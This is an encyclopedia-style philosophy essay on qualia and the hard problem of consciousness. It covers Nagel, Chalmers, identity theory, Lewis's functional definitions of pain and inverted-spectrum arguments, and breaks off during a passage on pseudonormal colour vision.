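# Qualia and the hard problem: can felt character be specified in functional, representational or dispositional terms?

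## What felt character is, and what identifying it with something else requires

In the philosophy of mind, qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, the way coffee tastes, or the way a stubbed toe hurts. Philosophers also call what it is like to have an experience its phenomenal character, or felt character. Few of them doubt that experiences go along with events in the brain, have typical causes and effects, or carry information about the world and the body. They disagree about whether the feel is something more than these. Some identify it with a causal role, with what the experience represents, or with a set of dispositions to react. Others reply that every such description leaves the feel out, and a smaller group holds that there is no feel, only the appearance of one. Much of this argument depends on what people mean by "qualia" and what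 they mean when they say that felt character is something else, such as a causal role.

### What it is like

Philosophers usually describe phenomenal character with a phrase from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he wrote that an organism's having conscious experience means, basically, that there is "something it is like to be that organism".

Nagel explains in a footnote that "what it is like" refers to how an experience is for the subject, not what it resembles. The phrase can be misread because someone who asks what a strange fruit tastes like usually wants a comparison with other fruit. His example is the bat, which finds its way by echolocation. He wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic by day and catching insects in the mouth at dusk learns only what it would be like for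 a human to behave as a bat does.

None of this breaks the notion down into simpler parts, and many writers doubt that anyone can. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel (2016) uses examples instead: sensory experiences, mental imagery, vivid emotions and dreams. He argues that defining the notion by example doesn't commit us to dualism (the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different), to the privacy of experience, or to infallible knowledge of one's own mind. It is unsettled what else belongs on the list. Galen Strawson thinks that understanding a sentence has a feel beyond any inner voice or imagery. But everyone includes the toe and the coffee, and those examples are enough to raise the problem.

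### Four things people call "qualia"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, which Michael Tye revised in September 2025, separates four uses of the word.

In the broad sense, qualia are the qualities that a person notices when attending to what an experience is like, and that together make up its phenomenal character. Charles Sanders Peirce seems to have had something like this in mind when he introduced the word "quale" into philosophy in 1866. Tye uses the word in this broad sense, which leaves open what these qualities are.

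C. I. Lewis, writing in 1929, tied the word "qualia" to sense data, which an old theory of perception describes as private, picture-like items standing between a perceiver and the object perceived. Tye compares a sense datum to a painting of a dalmatian, in which a viewer can notice both the dog and the blobs of paint. Qualia in Lewis's sense correspond to the paint, because they are properties of the inner picture itself. The theory lost favour during the twentieth century, and some philosophers began to doubt qualia because they doubted sense data. But Kind (2026) points out in *Qualia* that one can believe experience has qualitative aspects without believing in inner pictures.

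In a later use of the term, qualia are intrinsic features of the experience itself, which it has in its own right, as an object has its mass but not its weight, which depends on gravity. These qualia are open to introspection, distinct from what the experience represents, and solely responsible for its phenomenal character. Two experiences could present exactly the same scene and still differ in qualia of this kind. Tye thinks this may now be the most common use, and he counts Nagel and Ned Block among those who believe in such qualia.

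In the strictest sense of the word, which Tye associates with Daniel Dennett, qualia are also nonphysical and ineffable, and whoever has them cannot be mistaken about them.

Philosophers who seem to disagree about whether there are qualia may be using the word in different senses. Suppose one philosopher says that there are no qualia, and another, who has just burnt her tongue, replies that there obviously are. The first may mean only that the feel of a burn is a matter of how the experience presents the tongue, with no intrinsic, non-representational property involved. The second may mean only that it hurts. These claims are compatible, and Tye's position combines them. He takes for granted that there are qualia in the broad sense, but he is also among the philosophers who have argued that introspection reveals no intrinsic, non-representational ones. He advises readers to treat claims that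 there are no qualia with some caution.

Some people who deny qualia do mean that experiences have no feel, though. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) distinguishes a weak view, that feels are real but introspection wrongly presents them as ineffable, intrinsic and so on, from a strong view, which he defends, that experiences have no feels at all. (His labels "classic", "diet" and "zero" qualia mark how much a writer takes the word to imply.) Asking deniers whether there is anything it is like to burn one's tongue is the quickest way to find out which sort of denial they intend.

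### The hard problem

The best-known account of why felt character is so difficult to explain is David Chalmers's. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, began with phenomena that people associate with the word "consciousness" and that science can expect to explain:

- the ability to discriminate, categorise and react to stimuli
- the integration of information
- the reportability of mental states
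- a system's access to its own internal states
- the focus of attention
- the deliberate control of behaviour
- the difference between wakefulness and sleep

He called these the easy problems, though he expected the details to take a century or two.

These problems are easy because each is a question about how a system performs some function, where "function" covers any causal role in producing behaviour, and explaining a function means specifying a mechanism that performs it. For a system's states to be reportable, for example, is just for the system to be able to report on them. Once a scientist has found the mechanism that retrieves the information and passes it on to speech, most of the explanation is complete. Someone who objected that this explains how the system makes reports, but not why its states are reportable, would have misunderstood the word "reportable". Chalmers makes the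 same point about genes. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, no further question remained about why it should count as a gene, because being a gene consists in doing that job.

Experience does not seem to fit the pattern. Even with a full account of how the visual system discriminates light of a certain wavelength, categorises it and makes the result available for speech, one can still ask, without any obvious mistake about words, why all this comes with an experience of vivid red, or with any experience. That question is the hard problem. Chalmers allows that experience may turn out to play an important cognitive role, but he claims that an account of the role would not by itself be an account of the experience.

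He applied the point to theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because such oscillations might bind an object's colour and shape together. If they do, the theory explains binding, but it assumes a link between binding and experience without explaining it.

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett called the division into easy and hard problems "a major misdirector of attention". He imagines a vitalist, a believer in a special life force, who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, development and growth are only the easy problems of life. Biologists were right to ignore any leftover problem of life itself, and Dennett thinks students of consciousness should do the same with the hard problem. Chalmers had already answered this comparison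 in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He argues that what needed explaining about life was always a set of functions, such as reproduction and metabolism. Experience is itself one of the things we set out to explain, so a new theory cannot discard it as biologists discarded the vital spirit. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that experience is a matter of functions too. The two sides disagree about whether the concept of experience, like the concept of a gene, is the concept of something that does a certain job.

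Even if felt character can't be specified in functional, representational or dispositional terms, it does not follow that it exists in addition to what those terms describe. Lightning, for example, is electricity, though people once sensibly wondered whether it was.

### What an identification claims

In this debate, to identify phenomenal character with something else is to claim that it is the very same property as one we can also describe in other terms. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) insisted on the strict sense of "is", as in "7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5". "You cannot correlate something with itself," Smart wrote. Detectives correlate footprints with burglars, but they do not correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. Likewise, science has shown that a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge, not a separate thing that accompanies one.

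The claim also has to be general. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, distinguishes identifying one particular pain (Jones's, at six in the morning) with one particular stimulation of Jones's C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, from identifying pain as a type with C-fibre stimulation as a type. Theories of felt character concern types, since they are about what it is for anyone to feel a certain way.

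Correlation is much weaker than identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of the Wiedemann–Franz law, a law of nature by which a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity. The two conductivities are still distinct properties.

Supervenience lies in between. One family of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. A forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule must also copy its shapes and colours, because these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules, but she need not copy its price. The "cannot" can be stronger or weaker. If it means only that the laws of nature rule out the difference, even dualists can accept that experience supervenes on the physical, and almost all do. The disputed question is whether, if the laws were different, there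 could be a zombie, which is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks experience.

Even the strongest kind of supervenience is not enough for identity. A perfect sphere with surface area A has volume V = A^(3/2) / (6√π), so no two spheres could differ in one without differing in the other, whatever the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity states Leibniz's law, that identical things share all their properties. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its area by four and its volume by eight. Something is therefore true of the area that is false of the volume, so they are two different properties.

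Representationalism, the view that the feel of an experience is a matter of what it represents, comes in an identity version and a supervenience version. Finding two experiences that felt the same but represented different things would count against the identity version but not the supervenience version. However, the supervenience version is less informative. As Bennett (2025) observes in *Supervenience*, a supervenience thesis states that one set of facts constrains another but does not explain why.

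Leibniz's law applies to a thing's own properties, not to what a person knows about it, which depends on how the person thinks of it. Smart considers the objection that aches cannot be brain processes because an illiterate peasant can talk perfectly well about his aches while knowing nothing about his brain. If that reasoning worked, people who always slept through the dawn, and had a name only for the Evening Star, would show that it is not the Morning Star, when in fact both are Venus.

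Some identities can be established by analysis alone. Anyone who understands the terms and can do arithmetic can work out that 7 is the smallest prime above 5. Other identities are a posteriori, meaning that reflection on the concepts alone can't reveal them. A medieval brewer could have understood the word "water" perfectly without knowing that water is H2O. Smart thought the identity of sensations with brain processes was of this second kind. He held that "ache" does not mean the same as any description of a brain process, but that someone who reports an ache is reporting a brain process. Place, another early defender of the view, called it "a reasonable scientific hypothesis", comparable to the one about lightning.

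How much Chalmers's further question can prove depends on the kind of identity being claimed. If the concept of pain is the concept of a certain causal role, then asking why that role comes with pain should sound confused, and to most people it does not. A philosopher who holds this view can reply that conceptual truths are not always obvious, but still has to explain why the question seems to make sense. The question is less of a problem for an a posteriori identification, which would lead us to expect it to seem open.

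Smart described his identities between sensations and brain processes as contingent, meaning that they might have been otherwise. Kripke argued that a true identity statement is necessary when both of its terms are rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation. If "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid designators, the claim that pain is C-fibre stimulation would be refuted by any possible case of one without the other, even one that never occurs.

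Nagel thought that we want to understand how an identification could be true, as well as know that it is. When we hear that X is Y, we usually have a rough idea how the two terms could refer to the same thing. With a feeling and a physical event we have no such idea, and Nagel compared our position to that of a pre-Socratic philosopher who is told that matter is energy. He did not conclude that physicalism is false. Someone who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without knowing how that could be. So an identification can be true and well supported and still baffle us. Our bafflement is a reason to want a better theory, but without further argument it is not a reason to think the theory false.

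### Three positions

Frankish compares the ways philosophers have responded to felt character with the ways one could respond to apparent psychokinesis. If a man seems to bend spoons with his mind, one could revise physics to make room for his powers, accept the powers and look for a known force behind them, or suspect a trick and try to find out how he does it.

| Position | Accepts felt character? | Accepts an identification? |
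|---|---|---|
| Dualist realist | Yes | Not with any physical property; laws of nature connect the two |
| Physicalist realist | Yes | Usually, for example with a neural, functional, representational or dispositional property |
| Illusionist | No, though experiences seem to have it | No, because there is nothing to identify; the task is to explain the seeming |

The illusionist's "seeming" cannot be a feel, or the theory would explain one feel with another. Frankish therefore describes this seeming in terms of how introspection represents our sensory states and what judgements we are disposed to make about them.

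The table simplifies the literature. A physicalist can claim that felt character supervenes on the physical without asserting an identity. Russellian monists hold that consciousness depends on intrinsic natures of the basic constituents of matter, which physics does not describe, and Tye regards the question whether they count as physicalists as a verbal one. Identifying qualia with something else does not always make a philosopher a physicalist either, since some identify qualia with representational properties that they consider irreducible. Physicalists who do assert an identity have the most to prove, because an opponent can refute them with a single case in which either the proposed property or the felt character is present without the other.

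## Defining an experience by its causal role

Smart worried that even if an ache is a brain process, the person who has it must pick it out as an ache by some feature, most obviously how it feels. His theory would then eliminate nonphysical processes but still leave nonphysical properties. He credited this objection to the philosopher Max Black and thought it the strongest of the eight he discussed. Functional definitions of experience grew out of his reply.

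### Reports that leave the topic open

Smart proposed that when someone reports an orange after-image, she means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she is awake, her eyes are open and there is an orange in front of her in good light. Such a report is topic-neutral, meaning that it leaves open what sort of thing is going on, which could be a process in the brain or in an immaterial soul. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report that someone is in the room when a doctor is there. Smart thought this also explained why nobody manages to identify any properties of "raw feels". The process can have many properties that the report doesn't specify, just as the doctor has many that the word "someone" doesn't specify.

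Smart's reply works only if people can notice that two inner events are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he was not sure that they can.

His formula is also too loose. My breathing now is like my breathing when I look at an orange, so it fits the formula, but it isn't an after-image. The American philosopher David Lewis tightened the formula in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) by requiring it to give an experience's typical causes and effects, not things that merely accompany it. He also let these causes and effects include other experiences. This allowed him to explain why we can usually tell what we are experiencing, since an experience tends to cause a further experience directed at it. David Armstrong independently reached much the same view. In a 1968 sentence that Lewis quotes in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Armstrong describes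 a mental state as one "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and in some cases also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus.

A bicycle combination lock illustrates this kind of definition. All we need to know about its unlocked state is that setting the right combination typically causes it, and that it typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls gently. If we take the lock apart, we may find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for this lock, being unlocked is having its slots in line.

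Behaviourism analyses mental states as dispositions to behave. Lewis kept its idea that the link between pain and wincing is partly a matter of what "pain" means. But behaviourists have trouble explaining how a perfect actor could merely pretend to be in pain for the rest of his life, or how a paralysed woman could have pain she can never show. On Lewis's account, pain is an inner state that typically causes wincing, so either can occur without the other.

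### Six platitudes about pain

Definitions by cause and effect risk being circular. Pain causes distress, and distress is presumably, in part, something that pain causes. To avoid the circle, Lewis used a device from Frank Ramsey, which he explained with a detective story. A detective tells the people in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but the story gives them a meaning. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X must be Plum, because "X" means the person who did what X does in the story.

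Lewis proposed treating common-sense psychology as a story of this kind, with "pain" and the other mental words in the place of "X", "Y" and "Z". His own account stays general, but a small example shows each step. Here are six platitudes about pain:

1. Cuts, burns and blows typically cause pain.
2. Pain typically causes wincing and crying out.
3. Pain typically causes distress.
4. Pain typically causes the belief that one is injured.
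5. Distress and the belief that one is injured typically combine to cause a person to protect the injured part.
6. Numbing the injured part typically ends pain.

The list contains three mental terms: "pain", "distress" and "the belief that one is injured", which can count as a single name for present purposes. The other words, such as "cuts", "wincing" and "causes", are ones we understand without any help from psychology. Join the six sentences with "and", then put x for pain, y for distress and z for the belief:

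> Cuts, burns and blows typically cause x; x typically causes wincing, crying out, y and z; y and z together typically cause a person to protect the injured part; and numbing the injured part typically ends x.

Call this R(x, y, z). It is not yet true or false, because x, y and z don't stand for anything in particular. The Ramsey sentence adds that there are such things:

> ∃x ∃y ∃z R(x, y, z)

That is, there are three states related to one another, to injuries and to behaviour in the ways listed. Any three states that stand in those relations satisfy the open sentence and make the Ramsey sentence true. Suppose that in human beings three neural states do so, and call them N1, N2 and N3. They are then a realization of the little theory. To turn the theory into a definition, Lewis adds that the realization is unique:

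> pain = the x such that, for some y and z, x, y and z are the only three states, in that order, for which R(x, y, z)

The right-hand side of the definition contains no mental words. The definition is no longer circular because it introduces all three states together, and pain is the first of them.

Six platitudes are too few, though. A signal in the nerves of a burnt hand also results from the burn, leads to wincing, distress and the belief, and stops when someone numbs the hand, so it fits x as well as N1 does. A longer list would exclude it, for instance by adding that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Lewis meant the theory to include everything about mental states that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. He also allowed for some platitudes to be false, so the theory can require only that most of them are true, such as any five of the six.

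If nothing comes close to satisfying the theory, "pain" names nothing, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has no moon. Lewis at first said that "pain" would also name nothing if two different sets of states satisfied the theory equally well, as with "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. He later leaned towards calling the name ambiguous instead, in *Reduction of Mind*.

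The definition changes what a scientist has to do to establish an identity. Smart preferred the brain-process theory to dualism because it was simpler. Lewis thought simplicity unnecessary, because the identity follows from two premises:

- Pain is the state that plays the pain role (from the meaning of "pain").
- N1 is the state that plays the pain role (from physiology).
- Therefore pain is N1.

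### Martians and madmen

The conclusion that pain is N1 may look odd for a functional definition, since N1 is a neural state. But the definition uses the causal role only to identify the state that fills it. Block, in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, distinguishes a state that we pick out by its causal role from a state that consists in having the role. In the lock example, the state that lets the lock open is the alignment of the slots in its discs. Having some state or other that lets the lock open is a more abstract property, which a lock with magnets and no discs could share. Philosophers call the more abstract property the role property, and the state that fills the role its realizer or occupant.

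Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) shows why it matters which of these we call pain. His Martian winces, complains and avoids injury as we do, but has a hydraulic system where we have neurons. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and this state plays the pain role in him. Lewis's madman is a human being with the same neural state that we have when we are in pain, but its causes and effects are different in him. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thought both were in pain, or at least that a credible theory should not rule this out.

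Alward's *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (2004) explains why simpler theories cannot count both the madman and the Martian as being in pain. If pain is the neural state that plays the pain role in us, the Martian has no pain, because he lacks that state. If being in pain is having some state that plays the role, the madman is not in pain, because none of his states plays it. Lewis's solution was to say that a person is in pain if he is in the state that usually plays the pain role for creatures of his kind, even if it does not play that role in him.

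| What being in pain is | Is the madman in pain? | Is the Martian in pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Having the neural state that plays the role in humans | Yes | No |
| Having a state that plays the role in oneself | No | Yes |
| Having the state that plays the role in one's own kind | Yes | Yes |

The choice of population therefore matters. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, discusses Lewis's four considerations: the population should be ours, since the concept of pain is ours; the individual should belong to it; he should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. For the madman, all but the third favour humans. For the Martian, all but the first favour Martians. For a mad Martian they are more evenly split, and Alward objects to the way Lewis weighs them.

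The title of Schwitzgebel's piece points to a stranger result. If the madman's pain depends on what usually happens in other people, killing enough of them might end it without anyone touching him. How serious this is depends partly on whether the dead still count as part of the population. But on Lewis's theory, whether someone is in pain depends partly on everyone else, while most people expect it to depend on what is happening in the sufferer.

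In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis uses "pain" to name the state that occupies the causal role, not the role property, so human pain is one state and Martian pain may be another. Humans and Martians can share the property of being in pain, which covers being in one state if you are human, another if you are Martian, and so on. Lewis denied that such a miscellaneous property could cause anything. Similarly, meat in a pan cooks because someone is frying it, not because it is either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. Since pain does cause things, he concluded that pain must be the state that occupies the role. Many philosophers use "pain" for the shared property instead. Lewis thought this difference superficial and said he had no idea whether he was a functionalist.

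The difference is less superficial for felt character. If the feel of pain is a role property, then we and the Martian can feel exactly the same, whatever we are made of. This view is functionalism about qualia, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. If the feel instead belongs to whatever occupies the role, then the role only helps us locate it, and its nature is a question for neuroscience. The definition of pain doesn't settle which view is right.

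Lewis also had to answer Kripke, who held that "pain" is a rigid designator. On Lewis's definition, the word refers to whatever state plays the pain role, which could have been a different one. Lewis asks you to remember a severe pain and then imagine a situation as similar as possible, except that a different state plays the role in you. He thought you could not tell the two situations apart without a laborious investigation. If "pain" were rigid, you would have no pain in the imagined situation, and the difference would be obvious. An opponent can reply that the situations might feel different even though you would say and believe the same things in both, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that a state's causal role determines how it feels.

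### Common sense or psychology

The platitudes came from common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism distinguishes theories based only on the meanings of mental words or other a priori knowledge from those that also use experiments.

Lewis takes the theory that defines mental states from common sense, though he changed his mind about how easily one could write it down. In 1972 he told readers to collect all the platitudes about mental states they could think of. In *Reduction of Mind* he compared knowledge of everyday psychology to knowledge of grammar. We can tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour sounds right, as we can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, without being able to state the principles we rely on.

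A scientific functionalist uses the same recipe but replaces the platitudes with an experimentally established theory. Her list might include how much stronger a stimulus must become before people notice the change, or how attention alters reports of pain. No one needs to know these things to understand the word "pain". Her identification is a posteriori, so she expects Chalmers's further question. But a definition based on detailed human data might exclude a Martian who satisfied every platitude but whose pain faded at a different rate.

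If common sense and psychology give pain different causal roles, a functionalist can accept at most one of them as defining the property of being a pain. As Block points out, being a pain can't be identical both to having one causal role and to having a different one, just as being the first president can't be the same property as being the father of the country.

### Pain and red-17

Philosophers who defend functional definitions like to use pain as their example. Pain is an easy case because it has striking effects on behaviour and typical causes that we can describe without mentioning sensations. Smart preferred after-images because he thought that being in pain involves being in distress, which a behaviourist could explain. Speaks (2006), in *Smart's defense of the identity theory*, notes that after-images, unlike perhaps pains, aren't accompanied by any stable set of dispositions to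 behave.

Like the after-image, the experience of a particular shade of red does not produce a typical behaviour such as wincing. Seeing red may lead one person to brake, another to pick a strawberry and a third to do nothing. The experience is distinguished by its cause, so Lewis suggested defining the sensation of red, roughly, as the state that red things tend to cause in someone with open eyes and good light. But many philosophers explain what it is for a thing to be red by its power to cause sensations of red, so the two definitions together are circular. Lewis thought that both could be correct, although no one could learn the meaning of either term from these definitions alone.

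Smart had avoided the circle by explaining colours through sorting. He suggested that calling something red means roughly that a normal observer would not easily pick it out of a heap of geranium petals but would pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. He didn't offer this as a translation, since a person can understand "red" without knowing anything about geraniums. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, used Ramsey's device again. He introduced the colour and the sensation together, as two things that jointly play a complicated role in what people see and do. The colour is the one that is apt to cause the other, and the sensation is the one it is apt to cause.

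That may work for red, but it is harder to see how it could work for one shade among many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of red-17, the exact shade of a certain rose. People looking at the rose know what it is like to see that shade, but if they are later shown samples of red-17 and red-18, they cannot reliably say which one matches the rose. Common sense therefore contains no platitudes specific to red-17, only general ones: that things of any given shade typically look alike in the same light, that a thing's looking a certain shade leads people to believe that it is that shade, and that neighbouring shades look similar. If we put variables into these platitudes, every shade gets a role with the same pattern, and the roles differ only in the shade of the object that causes the experience. Such a definition identifies which objects produce the experience of red-17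 in normal conditions, but it seems to give little information about how red-17 looks.

### Defining similarity and leaving the qualities undefined

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker was sympathetic to functionalism but accepted that individual qualities could not be defined by their causal roles. In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), he allowed that colours might look systematically different to two people whose experiences play the same roles, a case known as an inverted spectrum. If so, the quality that plays the blue role in me might play the yellow role in you, and no role can be part of what it is to be that quality. He proposed defining the relations between qualities instead.

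Suppose someone compares two paint samples. Her experiences of them are very similar, so she believes the samples are similar in colour and would use either to match a wall. A third sample gives her a very different experience, so she believes it is a different colour and puts it aside. Shoemaker suggests that qualitative similarity is the relation between experiences that tends to produce beliefs that the perceived objects are similar, and that qualitative difference is the relation that tends to produce beliefs that they differ. The experiences must belong to one person, who has them at the same time or has one while correctly remembering the other.

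It matters that these beliefs are about paint. Similar experiences also tend to make a person believe that her experiences are similar, but we can't use that belief to define similarity between experiences, because we would already have to know what the belief was about. Beliefs about objects don't raise this problem, at least if a functionalist can define belief and desire at all. Shoemaker claimed only that similarity between experiences was as good a candidate for functional definition as belief and desire.

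Having defined similarity between experiences functionally, Shoemaker could say what makes something a felt quality without naming any particular one. He called a state qualitative if a person is in it just when her experience has a certain felt character, such as the exact feel of her latest headache. Two experiences put her in the same qualitative state if they feel exactly alike. This gives a functional definition of when qualitative states are the same or different, so Shoemaker concluded that we can define the class of such states functionally even though we can't define its members that way.

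This is enough for other definitions to make use of felt qualities. Shoemaker's analysis of seeing something to be blue comes to roughly this:

- The person has a range of qualitative states that objects of different colours produce in her in standard conditions, and the more alike the colours, the more alike the states.
- She is now in the state that goes with blue, and she is in it because something blue is stimulating her eyes.
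- For these reasons she believes that there is something blue in front of her.

The analysis requires only that some state goes with seeing blue in a given person at a given time, and that state may differ from person to person. (Shoemaker admitted that the analysis needs repair, because someone who knows that blue things look green in a certain light can see that a thing is blue when it looks green.) To name a particular quality, we would have to attach the name directly, as Shoemaker imagined doing for the state that went with seeing blue in him in April 1974. This fixes what the name refers to but gives no general account of what it is to be in the state. He allowed that felt qualities may be ineffable in this limited sense.

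Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) describes a way for a materialist to fill the gap. On this view, the right functional organisation is enough for a system to have some qualia, but the physical nature of the states that occupy the functional roles determines which qualia they are. The view therefore gives up the idea that each felt quality is a functional property.

Shoemaker left open whether his definition could extend to pain and to comparisons between people. It suits perception, where experiences lead to beliefs about objects. To extend it to pain, he thought, one might have to treat pains as impressions of bodily injury, which can be mistaken like other perceptions. The definition also covers experiences that one person can compare, but no one can compare your red with mine unless, as he speculated, two people could merge into one who remembered both sets of experiences.

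### What the definitions assume

A functionalist can now describe pain without mental words, define similarity between experiences, and give an account of what it is to have some felt character or other. All three depend on assumptions that her opponents can question, and none of them describes the look of red-17 itself.

One assumption of Lewis's account is that mental words get their meaning from common-sense psychology. Lewis admitted that nobody introduced the word "pain" as part of a theory. He called that story a myth, but adopted the untested working hypothesis that our mental words mean what they would mean if it were true. His main evidence was that common-sense platitudes about mental states sound true by definition. The platitudes also need to be common knowledge, and people may not all think of pain in the same way. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* (2021) investigates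 how individuals differ in their ordinary thinking about pain. Small differences would not matter, since Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes hold. But if some people thought of pain mainly as bodily damage and others mainly as an experience, they might not be defining the same thing.

The definitions also assume that experiences have effects. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. Lewis pointed out in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* that his definition of experience makes this view self-contradictory. An epiphenomenalist is likely to answer that she understands her own view, so the definition cannot capture what she means by "experience".

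The assumption that matters most for felt character is that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. Lewis (1983) defended this in the last pages of *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* and its postscript, where he argued that pain is a feeling and that for a state to be pain is for it to feel painful. But one can accept a causal definition of the word "pain" and deny that it defines how pain feels. Don Locke, whom Shoemaker quotes at the start of *Phenomenal Similarity*, held that a sensation is a pain because injury causes it and it leads to pain behaviour, regardless of how it feels. On Locke's view, pains could feel quite different to different people and still all be pains. Lewis's definition covers the feel only if a state that plays the pain role in the usual way also hurts.

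## Testing causal roles with inverted and absent experience

Functionalists about felt character hold that the feel of an experience just is its causal role. If this is right, the same role can't occur with a different feel, or with none, so functionalists cannot accept Don Locke's view that states with the same causal role might feel quite different. Opponents of functionalism therefore look for possible cases in which the role stays the same while the feel is different (inverted qualia) or missing (absent qualia).

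### The inverted spectrum

In the best-known case, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Since both men would have learnt to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", they would sort flowers alike and never disagree about a colour word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* calls such a pair Nonvert and Invert. Both call a ripe tomato "red", but while Nonvert has the usual experience of it, Invert has the kind of experience most people have when they look at a cucumber.

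This brief version of the story does not threaten functionalism, because Invert and Nonvert may still differ in ways that a functional definition would count. For example, human colour vision is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped would judge some pairs of samples differently. Shoemaker avoided this problem by considering people who see only black, white and grey. Block prefers to imagine creatures very like us whose colour experience is symmetrical. Either case is enough to test functionalism, because a functionalist can hardly say that our experiences are functional states but theirs are not.

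Invert and Nonvert may also differ in what their experiences represent. Tye points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if Invert's experience represents the tomato as green, she and Nonvert will interact differently with the things around them. An opponent of functionalism has to say that both experiences represent the tomato as red and still feel different, which representationalists think is impossible.

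Even then, Invert and Nonvert may differ internally. Tye compares them to two computers that can multiply any two numbers but run different programs. To multiply six by seven, one might add up six sevens while the other looks up the answer in a stored table. A functionalist can say that Invert and Nonvert are alike only at a coarse level, and that their experiences feel different because of finer differences in how their minds work.

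How much an inversion would prove depends on what the two people share:

| What Invert and Nonvert share | What the case refutes, if it is possible |
|---|---|
| Their dispositions to behave | Behaviourism |
| Their functional organisation too | Functionalism |
| Their physical makeup too | Physicalism |

As Ross notes in *Spectrum Inversion*, a case of two people with inverted colour experiences refutes functionalism only if their experiences have the same causal relations to stimuli, to other mental states and to behaviour. These relations must match at whatever level of detail the functionalist thinks matters. That is difficult to check, since nobody has written out a detailed functional theory of any mental state.

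The phrase "other mental states" adds a complication, because Invert and Nonvert presumably have different beliefs about their experiences, since each has true beliefs about how things look to him or her. Shoemaker thought that a functional definition could require an experience to cause some belief about how it feels without specifying which belief. If so, Invert and Nonvert can still satisfy the same definition.

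Finally, the case must be possible, not just describable without contradiction. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who first used inverted qualia against functionalism in 1972, relied on the description being coherent. But it is just as coherent to suppose that water is not H2O, which is impossible if Kripke is right about identities.

### Inversion within one life

Shoemaker thought that if any case forces us to admit that inversion is possible, it is one in which a single person's colour experience inverts over time. She can compare how a tomato looks to her today with how it looked yesterday, but not with how it looks to her neighbour. Wittgenstein imagined someone who says that everything red looks blue to him today and everything blue looks red, and who remarks how cold the glowing coal looks. He recognises the change because he remembers how things looked before, and other people learn of it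 from what he tells them. Shoemaker added that the evidence need not be verbal. An animal trained to respond to one colour might suddenly respond in the same way to its opposite, and show surprise when no reward came.

Shoemaker and Block argue from this case to an inversion that nobody could detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their reasoning in four steps:

1. A person's colour experience could invert overnight.
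2. If so, she could go on to relearn the colour words, so that she again called glowing coal "red", while remembering that it used to look different.
3. If so, she could then forget how things used to look, and would behave just as if she had lost her memory and nothing else had happened.
4. If so, someone could have inverted experience from birth, and nothing in her behaviour would reveal it.

The argument depends on memory, and critics such as Dennett have doubted whether memory can be trusted here. Once the woman has relearnt her colour words, she applies them spontaneously, on the basis of how things look, as she used to. She seems to remember that things once looked very different, but she might reasonably wonder whether she is misremembering. After the amnesia nothing seems wrong to her, so perhaps her experiences have changed back. Block designed his Inverted Earth case to avoid these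 doubts by changing the colours of a person's surroundings rather than changing the person. Someone could also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth because they think it makes no sense to compare different people's experiences.

Even if all four steps are sound, they establish only that two people who behave alike could have different colour experiences, which a functionalist can allow. As long as the woman remembers the change, her experiences cause memories and reports that they would not cause in Nonvert. The amnesia removes that difference, but relearning the words may have left others, for instance in how her brain gets from the look of the coal to the word "red".

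### Pseudonormal vision

Colour science once seemed to offer a real case. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone, a kind of light-sensitive cell in the retina, and each type normally contains its own pigment. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, calls them R-, G- and B-cones. She uses a simple model in which the visual system compares the average stimulation of the three types (r, g and b) and sends the results to the brain along two channels:

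> C₁ = r − g
>
> C₂ = g + r − b

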